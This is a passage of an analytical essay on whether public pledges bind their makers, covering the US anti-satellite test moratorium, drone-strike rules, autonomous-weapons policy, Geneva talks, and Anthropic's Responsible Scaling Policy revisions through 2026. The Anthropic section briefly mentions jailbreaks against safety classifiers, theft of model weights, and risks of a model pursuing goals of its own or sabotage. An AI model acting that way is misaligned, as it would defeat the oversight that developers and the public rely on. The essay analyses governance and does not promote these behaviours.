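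Vice President Kamala Harris announced on 18 April 2022 that the United States "commits not to conduct destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing". The government said it wanted to make this a new international norm of responsible behaviour. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022), its reason was that such tests threaten the long-term use of space. Debris can hit any satellite or crewed station, whoever owns it, and more and more states and companies depend on satellites. Any government with an interest in satellites could adopt this reason, whereas France's reason in 1974 applied only to a country whose weapons programme had reached a certain stage.

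The United States gave up little by making the pledge. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) noted that the country had converted a missile-defence interceptor to destroy a satellite in 2008, but had not stated an intention to field a dedicated anti-satellite missile since the Cold War. Debris also threatens the United States more than most countries, because its armed forces and economy rely heavily on satellites. The pledge covers only "destructive" tests, so the United States can still test the missiles against simulated targets. Harris did not promise to refrain from using such missiles in war or to give up other kinds of anti-satellite weapon.

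In 1983 the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space, as long as other countries, including the United States, also refrained. The United States later destroyed one of its own satellites, Solwind, in a test. Harris did not make the 2022 pledge conditional on other countries' restraint.

Canada made the same commitment in May 2022, New Zealand in July, Japan and Germany in September, and Britain and South Korea in October, according to the Arms Control Association's *Seven Countries Join ASAT Test Ban* (2022). South Korea's representative at the United Nations said his country was following the United States and asked others to "join the relay", as quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *UK and South Korea pledge not to conduct anti-satellite weapons tests*. All 27 members of the European Union later made a joint commitment. They make up most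 of the 34 followers that the Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* counted by 2023.

In December 2022 the General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions, to call on all states to commit not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. Only the United States, Russia (and before it the Soviet Union), China and India have destroyed satellites in weapons tests, and of these only the United States has made the pledge. Russia and China have long promoted their own treaty against placing weapons in space, but the United States opposes that treaty.

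The lawyer Michael Listner, in *Two Years After the ASAT Test Ban* (2024), argues that the United States gave up something major for something trivial, without considering that its rivals would not reciprocate. He is right that they would not. But the loss looks smaller than he suggests, since the United States kept the missiles, the right to use them and the option of testing them without making debris. It also avoided polluting orbits that it uses more than anyone else.

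The moratorium was still in place in 2025, when the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium* argued for keeping it. More than 2,500 pieces of debris from a Chinese test in January 2007 were still in orbit 18 years later. The foundation's decision to make the case suggests that supporters no longer took the moratorium for granted. Its status in 2026 is unclear.

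### Whether the pledge is law

Lawyers at McGill University concluded in *Commentary on the US commitment not to conduct direct-ascent anti-satellite testing*, the week of the announcement, that the United States had bound itself, because Harris had spoken in clear and specific terms, to the world at large, as head of the National Space Council, and while her government was promoting rules for space. In *Statement on the US Destructive ASAT Missile Test Ban*, Boley and Byers also held that a clear declaration by someone with the power to make it is legally binding towards all other states.

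The argument that the American promise is legally binding is strong if the 1974 judgment is the only guide. "Commits" is a plainer word than any that French officials used. A vice president cannot bind a state by virtue of office alone, but Harris's role on space policy probably gave her the authority. The circumstances weaken the argument, however. No lawsuit prevented the United States from negotiating, and it could have proposed a treaty, which the judges in 1986 considered the normal way to accept an obligation. American officials described a norm of responsible behaviour, and other governments treated the promise as a voluntary political commitment.

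That reaction is also evidence against a customary rule. No government appears to have said that international law already required it to refrain from testing. European Spaceflight's *EU Member States Commit to Not Test Direct-Ascent ASAT Systems* reported that the European Union's members saw their commitment as a first step towards a legally binding one. Harris said that the United States and its partners had to write new rules, and the General Assembly asked states to commit themselves, which it would hardly have needed to do if they already had a duty to refrain. A study by Volynskaya for the Secure World Foundation examines whether such pledges could develop into customary law or a treaty, but it starts from the usual view that they are only "politically binding".

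State practice is also weak, despite the number of participants. Most of the states that joined had never tested such a weapon, so their restraint changed nothing. A rule would specially affect the four countries that have tested one, and three of them stayed out. Some space lawyers see another route through the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which guarantees all states the freedom to explore and use space. They think the treaty could gradually come to rule out tests that leave long-lasting debris. But Russia, China and India are parties to it, so a new reading would need their acceptance too.

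Governments can also word a pledge so that it is political rather than legally binding. Alfred Rubin (1977), in *The International Legal Effects of Unilateral Declarations*, expected statesmen to consult the Court's formulation whenever they considered making a declaration. If they do, the 1974 ruling will seldom bind a government unexpectedly again, and a government that calls its promise voluntary has usually chosen not to make it legally binding.

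### Applying the 1974 test to a statement about AI

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to accounts their governments published afterwards, both affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They made the statement because of AI, since a program could in principle make that decision or come close to making it.

Both men were heads of state, so neither needed special authority to bind his country. Their words were public, and it does not matter that they appeared in official summaries of a conversation, because the judges in 1974 counted a communiqué from the French president's office.

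The wording is a much greater obstacle. Biden and Xi affirmed a need but did not say that their governments would meet it, or for how long. When Giscard d'Estaing said that a round of tests would be the last, anyone could check by watching for another explosion. "Human control" has no such obvious test. Suppose a program analyses radar signals, reports that missiles are on their way and recommends a launch, and an officer has ninety seconds to approve it. If the officer does, a human has made the decision, though perhaps only in form. On a narrow reading, the government has kept to the statement, which covers the decision to use the weapons but not the warnings and advice before it.

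The circumstances also count against a legal obligation. France made its statements while two states were suing it over the tests, and it had reason not to negotiate. Biden and Xi were already talking and could have signed an agreement, so their position was closer to that of Mali and Burkina Faso.

The best argument that the affirmations created an obligation uses Franck's test. Each president made the affirmation to the one listener with the most at stake, and each government might rely on the other's, for instance by keeping its forces at a lower state of alert. But a listener can reasonably assume only as much as the speaker has expressed, and officials who draft summit texts know the difference between affirming a need and undertaking to do something. So probably neither country bound itself. Even if one had, the other would struggle to find a court to hear its claim, because neither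 accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice.

Different wording could have changed the answer. If a president told the General Assembly that his country would never allow a machine to authorise the use of a nuclear weapon, and that it regarded this as a legal commitment, the promise would be specific, public and addressed to every state. A later government could lawfully abandon it only by showing that the withdrawal was not arbitrary.

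## American accounts of drone strikes and autonomous weapons

Most official promises are ordinary policy, which the government that made them or a later one can change. The United States has published limits on its own use of drone strikes and of weapons that choose their own targets. Barack Obama wrote the first versions, and Donald Trump and Joe Biden have since rewritten, dropped or restored parts of them. These changes are evidence of how far published reasons restrain later officials.

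### The rules of the Obama years

The United States has used drones to kill suspected terrorists outside its war zones since 2002, and strikes increased steeply after Obama took office. In March 2010 Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, gave the government's first full legal defence of the strikes in a speech to the American Society of International Law. He said that the country was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda, the Taliban and associated forces, and could also act in self-defence. He also said that those who chose the targets obeyed the law of war, which requires them to attack only military targets and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. He said that whether they would target a person in another country depended on how imminent the threat was, on that country's sovereignty, and on whether it was willing and able to suppress the threat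 itself.

Koh did not explain how officials weighed these considerations, nor did he apply them to a particular strike. Philip Alston, then the United Nations expert on extrajudicial executions, complained two months later that outsiders still could not tell who was a lawful target or what happened when a strike went wrong.

Obama's guidance of May 2013 was more exact. It covered strikes outside "areas of active hostilities", meaning anywhere but war zones such as Afghanistan. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be unfeasible. Officials also needed "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilian would be killed or injured. Obama called this "the highest standard we can set". It was much stricter than the law of war requires, but the White House presented it as policy rather than a legal obligation, so it supplied practice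 without *opinio juris*.

"Near certainty" also describes what officials believe before a strike, and they can be sincerely wrong. In January 2015 a strike near the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan killed Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto, two aid workers whom al-Qaeda was holding hostage. Obama announced the deaths and said that hundreds of hours of surveillance had given no sign of the hostages. No one could therefore tell from the death toll alone whether officials had met the standard.

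In July 2016 Obama ordered the director of national intelligence to publish strike and casualty figures every year and to address differences from independent counts. The first release reported that 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities had killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 civilians from 2009 to 2015. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a London newsroom that tracked strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, put civilian deaths in the same years at between 380 and 801, so even its lowest figure was more than three times the government's highest.

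The director's office replied that it had intelligence outsiders lacked and that armed groups spread false reports of civilian deaths. Both points may explain part of the gap. But the Bureau published its count strike by strike, while the government gave one total for seven years, with no breakdown by country or date. Nobody outside the government could find out why the two counts differed on a disputed strike.

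### What later presidents kept

In March 2017 Trump designated parts of Yemen and Somalia as areas of active hostilities, so Obama's guidance no longer applied there. That October he replaced the guidance. Targets no longer had to pose an imminent threat, and officers in the field no longer needed senior officials in Washington to approve each strike. The new text still required "near certainty" that civilians would not be harmed. Officials in the Biden administration later found that the detailed rules for some countries had lowered this to "reasonable certainty" for adult men.

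The Trump administration also missed the annual casualty report due in May 2018, and in March 2019 Trump revoked the order that required it. A White House spokesman called the reports "superfluous" and said they distracted intelligence officers from their main task. But a law Congress passed in late 2017 still required the Defense Department to report each year on civilian casualties in its own operations, and Trump could not revoke it by executive order. The law did not cover strikes by the Central Intelligence Agency, so the public lost the official figures for those.

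Biden required White House approval for strikes outside war zones from his first day in office, and in October 2022 he signed a policy that restored the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm any civilians. Trump loosened the rules again in early 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave commanders more freedom to order strikes without approval from Washington.

The number of strikes changed along with the rules. American forces carried out about 14 strikes in Somalia in 2016 and more than 60 in 2019. The number fell to fewer than 20 a year under Biden, then rose above 100 in 2025. The rules were not the only cause, because Trump withdrew most American troops from Somalia at the end of his first term and armed groups gained and lost ground. Still, the figures provide no evidence that the explanation published in 2013 restrained anyone once a president had replaced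 the rules.

The phrase "near certainty" outlasted the Obama administration. Trump's officials kept it in 2017 while weakening what it required, which suggests that they saw a disadvantage in dropping it openly. Secrecy made it easier to weaken. Obama's White House issued a summary of its guidance immediately but released the text only in 2016, after the American Civil Liberties Union sued. Trump's 2017 rules came out in 2021 and Biden's 2022 policy in 2023, both after lawsuits. For most of those years, critics could not hold officials to the exact wording.

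### The boat strikes

On 2 September 2025 the United States destroyed a boat in the Caribbean and killed eleven people, whom Trump called drug traffickers. By the end of the year American forces had carried out more than thirty such strikes there and in the eastern Pacific, killing more than a hundred people. The strikes continued into 2026.

Two days after the first strike, Trump wrote to Congress that the United States had acted in self-defence because some states in the region were unable or unwilling to deal with the threat. The administration later notified Congress that the country was in an armed conflict with drug cartels and that their members were "unlawful combatants". The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions other agencies treat as binding, wrote a longer analysis. By the end of 2025 some members of Congress had read it, but the government had not published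 it.

Koh used these concepts in 2010, but he could point to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to a law in which Congress authorised force against those responsible. Congress had not authorised force against the cartels. The public statements also did not explain the hardest steps in the argument, which are how selling drugs amounts to an armed attack and why smugglers count as a force fighting the United States. If the premise is only that a group's trade kills many Americans, it would cover a great many people.

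The government pleaded self-defence, as it had over Nicaragua, and so still conceded that force needs a legal justification. But other governments cannot test an argument they have not seen, and most of those that reacted were hostile. The United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, said in October 2025 that the strikes violated international human rights law. The earlier accounts gave the 2025 government language to reuse but did not oblige it to argue its case as fully as Koh had.

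### A directive on autonomous weapons

In November 2012, the Defense Department published Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) credits the United States with being the first country to publish such a detailed policy on them. The directive is an internal order that binds the department's staff while it remains in force. It defines a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

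American officials have long said that "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation, and that nobody has to approve each target. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles can satisfy the rule, since a trained officer decides when to switch it on and knows what it will fire at. The word resembles the vague reasons that do not become commitments under Frederick Schauer's argument, because two people can both accept it and still disagree about whether each important weapon meets it.

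The directive works through procedure by requiring senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Exemptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden attack. Lawfare has pointed out that the directive determines only when this extra review applies, and neither bans nor permits any particular weapon.

In January 2023, the Department of Defense announced a revised version, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), with a flow chart to help staff work out whether a project needs senior approval. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, describes it in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) as the first major update since 2012. Human Rights Watch welcomed some new design and review requirements but objected to changes in the definitions. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told the trade publication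 Breaking Defense (2023) that the clearer criteria were probably meant as a "green light" for project managers, who would now know what they had to satisfy.

There is little evidence that the review has ever stopped a weapon. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense suggested that either no project had the features that trigger the review or the department had waived it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need.

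The directive may nevertheless have restrained people because they misread it. A former official whose office rewrote it recalled in War on the Rocks that many inside the Pentagon believed it prohibited autonomous weapons, while campaigners outside imagined a secret stockpile of them. Officers who thought such weapons were forbidden are unlikely to have proposed any. If so, part of the restraint came from a mistaken belief about the policy, and the clearer 2023 text removed that restraint.

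Unlike the drone guidance, the directive survived Trump's first term almost unchanged. It had burdened the armed forces little because it blocked nothing they were ready to deploy. Conditions had changed by 2026. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for its autonomous warfare group in the 2027 budget. The group had started with $225 million.

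The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an updated directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. Trump's stated reasons were that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, while competitors used it with little regard for human oversight. He also required AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and made commanders responsible for ensuring that their use complies with privacy and civil liberties law. The memorandum ends with a standard clause that makes it unenforceable in court. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has published the new directive.

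Opinions differ on how much will change. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change". In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours a limited update. Bondar and Mande want a broader definition that includes the software that assigns targets to many drones at once. They argue that the decision to strike increasingly happens in this software, and that a rule about individual munitions would not cover it.

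Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) is more pessimistic. It cites as evidence the Pentagon's rejection, on 27 February, of the limits that the AI developer Anthropic had placed on military use of its models. Anthropic would not allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that today's most advanced models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. The same report notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any such model inside an autonomous weapon. The dispute is therefore weak evidence about what the department will build, but it shows that officials did not want a supplier to add limits to their own.

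Some members of Congress want to put parts of the directive into law. The NOTUS article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a 2026 defence bill that would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its safety tests with Congress. The bill mentions human judgment but does not say what that would consist of. If Congress passes it, the testing and reporting duties would be as hard for a president to remove as the casualty reports that survived 2019.

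### The Political Declaration

In February 2023 the State Department took the American approach abroad by announcing a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague. The declaration listed twelve sets of voluntary practices for states, such as rigorous testing, legal review and supervision by senior officials. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, traces these practices to the Pentagon's principles and to similar ones that NATO adopted in 2021. Months later, no state had been announced as an endorser.

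The State Department revised the Declaration and relaunched it that November, and the United States later described it to the United Nations as ten measures. The February version had asked states to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. This was its most specific promise, and Britain, France and the United States had already made it together in 2022. The November version dropped it and asked only for "appropriate care" from military personnel, where the earlier text had added "appropriate levels of human judgment", the best-known phrase of Directive 3000.09. The Declaration gained support after these changes, and by late 2024 the State Department listed 58 endorsing states, including Japan, South Korea and most of NATO, but neither China nor Russia.

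States that endorse the Declaration undertake to make their commitment public and to "release appropriate information regarding their implementation" of its measures. This loosely invites them to write accounts of their own compliance. The Declaration sets no deadline or format, each state decides which information is appropriate, and nobody collects what states release or comments on it.

It is not clear that any endorser has published an account of how it applies each measure. France published a policy in 2019, Australia in 2020 and Britain in 2022, all before the Declaration existed. The United States has published its directive and told the United Nations about its approach. Other governments can learn a ministry's intentions from a policy, but a full account would give the results of testing and legal review for a particular weapon, or at least a type of weapon.

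A state would have security reasons to withhold much of this, since test results can help an enemy defeat the weapon. Sweijs and Romansky (2024), in *International Norms Development and AI in the Military Domain*, treat such secrecy as an obstacle to verifying any norm on military AI, though one that technical and diplomatic measures might ease. They also describe "norm signalling", in which a state professes a norm for its reputation without changing its conduct. Without accounts from the 58 endorsers, outsiders cannot tell which of them are doing this.

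### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In 2019 they endorsed a set of guiding principles, but they have never agreed on what an autonomous weapon is or whether the outcome of the talks should be binding.

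*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes a working paper in which the American government set out its position before the conference of November 2026. The government proposed five more years of expert talks, leading to a non-binding text. It argued that the law of war already covers these weapons and that states can update non-binding rules faster as technology changes. It also argued that a treaty would create separate legal regimes, because it would apply only to the countries that ratified it. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, which opposes the American position, counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and about a dozen against.

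A clear majority at the conference backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened over the final two days. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the draft still asked states to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and by half past three they had been removed. Its chief delegate was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

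The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but left open whether it will be binding. They have until 2028, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026), a Swiss professor of international law, noted that diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Starting to develop rules is still more than the talks had achieved before, but Russia and the United States can each veto the text.

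### Seeds of custom, or a substitute for a treaty

One reading of this record is that published positions help form custom. Many countries have developed their own policies since 2012, and NATO's principles closely resemble the Pentagon's. Sweijs and Romansky cite research suggesting that powerful states' norms spread more easily, partly because those states have more chances to persuade others and partly because smaller states copy them. Once enough armed forces test and review their weapons in similar ways, a government that skips these steps might have to justify itself.

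That would be a de facto standard. The American government has been careful to keep it from becoming more by describing the Declaration as voluntary, which withholds *opinio juris*. But custom can also make conduct lawful, and American officials do make legal claims of that kind. The 2018 US working paper *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* drew on "existing State practice" to argue that autonomous functions can spare civilians. *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) suggested clarifying what the law of war requires by looking at how militaries have used such functions. The 2026 working paper again appealed to state practice, this time as a reason against new prohibitions.

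If these arguments lead to any customary law, it will be a permission. Permissions spread more easily than restraints, as the American claim to the continental shelf did. But almost no state objected to that claim, whereas more than a hundred governments want binding limits on autonomous weapons. Their position doesn't settle whether a permission will become custom, because a state that asks for a new prohibition may be conceding that current law contains none.

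Campaigners prefer a second reading, that the published positions are meant to prevent binding rules. When the Declaration appeared, an official of Stop Killer Robots called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and an attempt to undermine work on a treaty. At the time, the State Department gave critics some support by telling Breaking Defense that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding instrument and offering voluntary best practices instead. The *American Journal of International Law* article likewise observes that the voluntary approach aims to make military AI usable and implies that existing law is adequate.

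The order of events only partly fits this reading. Directive 3000.09 came out more than a year before the Geneva talks began, and its drafters were trying to solve an internal problem, since no one in the department knew which weapons needed approval. No government had yet formally proposed a treaty, so the directive cannot have been a reply to one. The Declaration fits better, because it appeared when a majority of states already wanted a treaty and its sponsor opposed one.

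Even so, the published positions did not decide the outcome in Geneva. Russia, which had endorsed no declaration, removed the word "negotiate" by withholding its consent. The American texts had the smaller effect of giving governments that were reluctant about a treaty a respectable alternative to support. Many endorsers of the Declaration also back a binding instrument, so they evidently do not see the Declaration as a replacement for one.

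The two readings would be distinguishable if the United States published the result of even one senior review, with the reasons for approving the weapon. Other governments could then ask why their own weapons, or Russia's, had not met the same tests. Until then, they can compare only policies, and the Pentagon must now revisit its policy every year.

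## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

A company can rewrite rules it wrote for itself, as each American president since Obama has rewritten the rules on drone strikes. The AI developer Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. It listed every revision publicly and gave reasons for most of them, so outsiders can compare what it promised with what it did when a promise was about to become hard to keep.

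### Thresholds, safety levels and the promise to pause

Anthropic built the policy out of promises to apply certain safeguards if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. The level of ability that triggers these safeguards is called the capability threshold. A model reaches the threshold for chemical and biological weapons when it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

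Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023. ASL-3 was stricter, with a deployment standard meant to prevent misuse and a security standard meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The weights needed protection because anyone who has them can run the model without its safeguards. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it better understood what stronger models could do.

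Anthropic originally promised to pause if tests showed that a new model had reached the weapons threshold before the filters for blocking dangerous questions were ready. It would have to hold the model back until the filters worked. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards to keep the risks "below acceptable levels".

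Anthropic also hoped the promise would lead its rivals to introduce similar policies, which might become voluntary industry standards or inform legislation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Amodei is not a neutral source, but the mechanism is plausible because AI developers compete hard for a small number of researchers.

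### Admitted lapses and a wider escape clause

When Anthropic replaced the first version in October 2024, it also reported where it had fallen short of it. The page of updates that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website lists four lapses:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the provisional tests of autonomy named in the policy with others that it thought better, but did not amend the policy, as one ambiguous passage may have required.
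- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step.
- In one area, the tests were not designed to establish the safety margin in the policy, which was meant to ensure that a model could grow roughly sixfold before it reached a threshold.

Anthropic judged that none of these four lapses had posed more than minimal risk. An outsider could hardly have discovered any of them, so the admission is good evidence that somebody at the company had compared its conduct with the text. The remedies are less reassuring, because Anthropic committed to improving its practice only for the missing techniques and changed the policy for the other three lapses. Version 2.0 allowed six months between full rounds of testing instead of three, clarified the ambiguous passage, and replaced the sixfold margin with informal estimates.

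The changes may well have been sensible. Anthropic said that the three-month deadline had pushed its teams to test often instead of improving their tests, and that nobody could yet calculate such a margin with confidence. But the company alone decided whether a rule was badly designed or merely inconvenient, and it could have given reasons either way.

Version 2.0 also widened the escape clause. Williams and Freund, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) but write in a personal capacity, compare the two wordings in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor were scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Version 2.0, from October 2024, allowed this if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was on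 track to do so imminently, without "equivalent" safeguards. In that case, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate the risk.

The 2023 policy described an emergency that few people would expect to see. From October 2024, Anthropic's promise to pause no longer held if a competitor had a strong model and weaker safeguards, which is an ordinary event in a competitive industry. This condition appeared only in a footnote, although the promise was at the top of the document.

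### The third safety level

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In its activation report, Anthropic said it had not established whether the model had crossed the weapons threshold. It applied the safeguards as a precaution because, although it had ruled this out for earlier models, it could no longer do so for Opus 4. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, stayed under ASL-2.

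The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, which are separate AI models that read users' questions and the model's answers and block help with weapons. Anthropic paid outsiders to find ways around the classifiers, known as jailbreaks, and vetted the customers it exempted from them. To protect the model's weights, it limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them, so that a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file.

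Here a burdensome promise clearly affected what the company did. Anthropic could have pointed out that its tests were inconclusive and released the model under ASL-2, but it treated the doubt as a reason for more caution. By its own account it did so "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company", so the case does not show what it would have done if keeping the promise had meant a year's delay.

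Anthropic had changed two other promises shortly before this release. One was to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, dropped this promise seven weeks before Anthropic had its first ASL-3 model. The company explained that thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, and promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

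The second change took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had covered every kind of insider except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic argued that the danger at this level comes from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the weights, so protecting against them would not change the risk much.

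The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable. The point about numbers is weaker, because a single employee who stole and published the weights would give an unguarded model to everyone able to run it. The argument would have been just as good in October 2024, when Anthropic set the standard. In the changelog, Anthropic explained why it excluded these insiders but not why it did so in the week before the standard first applied.

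### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged that giving up an implied unilateral pause was its biggest change. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. Most stricter measures became recommendations for the industry, including the think tank RAND's Security Level 4, which would protect model weights against theft by states.

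The new policy added two kinds of document, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and a risk report. In the roadmap, Anthropic sets itself public goals for safety work, which it says are not hard commitments, and reports whether it has met them. Every three to six months it publishes a risk report, in which it must explain whether and why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks.

The policy still provides for a pause in two narrow cases, both of which require that Anthropic has developed or will soon develop a model that crosses its threshold for automating research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, it will delay development as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their safeguards. Anthropic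 itself judges whether either case has arisen.

#### Competitors who made no promise

Anthropic's main reason was that risk depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains this argument, along with an admission that "this situation has not yet arisen".

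Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real. But the escape clause had already dealt with it, because a rival's weaker safeguards would have released Anthropic from its promise. Before the rewrite, the company started with strict safeguards and needed a reason to loosen them. It now starts with modest ones and promises stricter ones only if it has a clear lead or its competitors adopt them too.

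Anthropic could reply that using the clause would have been worse than dropping the promise. To use it, the company would have had to argue that it added little to the risk others were already creating, and it would have been tempted to do so even when this was false. That is a fair point, but the temptation remains in version 3.0, which still lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals. It must then explain the comparison in its risk report. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help hold the company to its mission.

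Williams and Freund also object that a pause could have helped to solve the collective problem, because a company that stopped would have sent a credible signal that the danger was serious and might have moved others to act. A risk report that calls the danger unacceptable while the company carries on will not have the same effect. They add that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should press for it harder than it has.

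Anthropic's reason, that its rivals are not bound, is also very general, because every developer can give it. Frederick Schauer argues that whoever offers a reason must accept it wherever it applies. By that argument, Anthropic must accept the same reason from other developers. By early 2026, eleven other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, many of them modelled on it. Williams and Freund worry that some will cite Anthropic's reasoning to weaken their own promises without publishing anything like a risk report in exchange.

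#### The incentive not to declare a threshold reached

The old policy attached such burdensome consequences to the higher thresholds that Anthropic had a motive to conclude that its models had not reached them. The evidence was seldom clear enough to settle the question. The models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, because stronger models had appeared by the time it was finished.

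The events of that February make the worry credible. One of the old thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks of the model pursuing goals of its own and explaining how it had dealt with them. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement to write an affirmative case. Anthropic had nevertheless published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched the previous model.

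In May 2025, the same incentive did not stop Anthropic from applying ASL-3 when the evidence was unclear, which suggests that a company resists it while the safeguards are manageable. Another remedy was to let somebody else decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry say that third parties should ideally judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Anthropic instead kept the decision for itself and reduced the consequences of crossing a threshold.

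#### Requirements that no company could meet alone

Anthropic added that a single company could not meet the requirements at the highest levels. Its example was RAND's Security Level 5, which aims to stop the most capable state attackers and which RAND itself calls "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

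The Level 5 example proves less than it seems to, because Anthropic also moved Security Level 4, a lower standard, into the recommendations. Perhaps no company could reach Level 4 alone at a bearable cost either, but the impossibility of Level 5 does not show this.

#### Readers who thought the pause was unconditional

Many people had taken the opening words of the promise literally. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. A defender of Anthropic can point out that anyone could have read the footnote. Williams and Freund answer that the company gave the impression of a binding commitment and failed to correct it.

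The critics have the stronger argument. Thomas Franck judged states' statements by whether the people with an interest at stake could reasonably take them as commitments, and an engineer who joined Anthropic because of the policy could reasonably have done so. A state that withdrew a binding declaration would also have to take into account how far others had relied on it. Anthropic had no such legal duty, but it lost trust, and Williams and Freund observe that people may now doubt its newer commitments as well.

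#### GovAI's researchers change their minds

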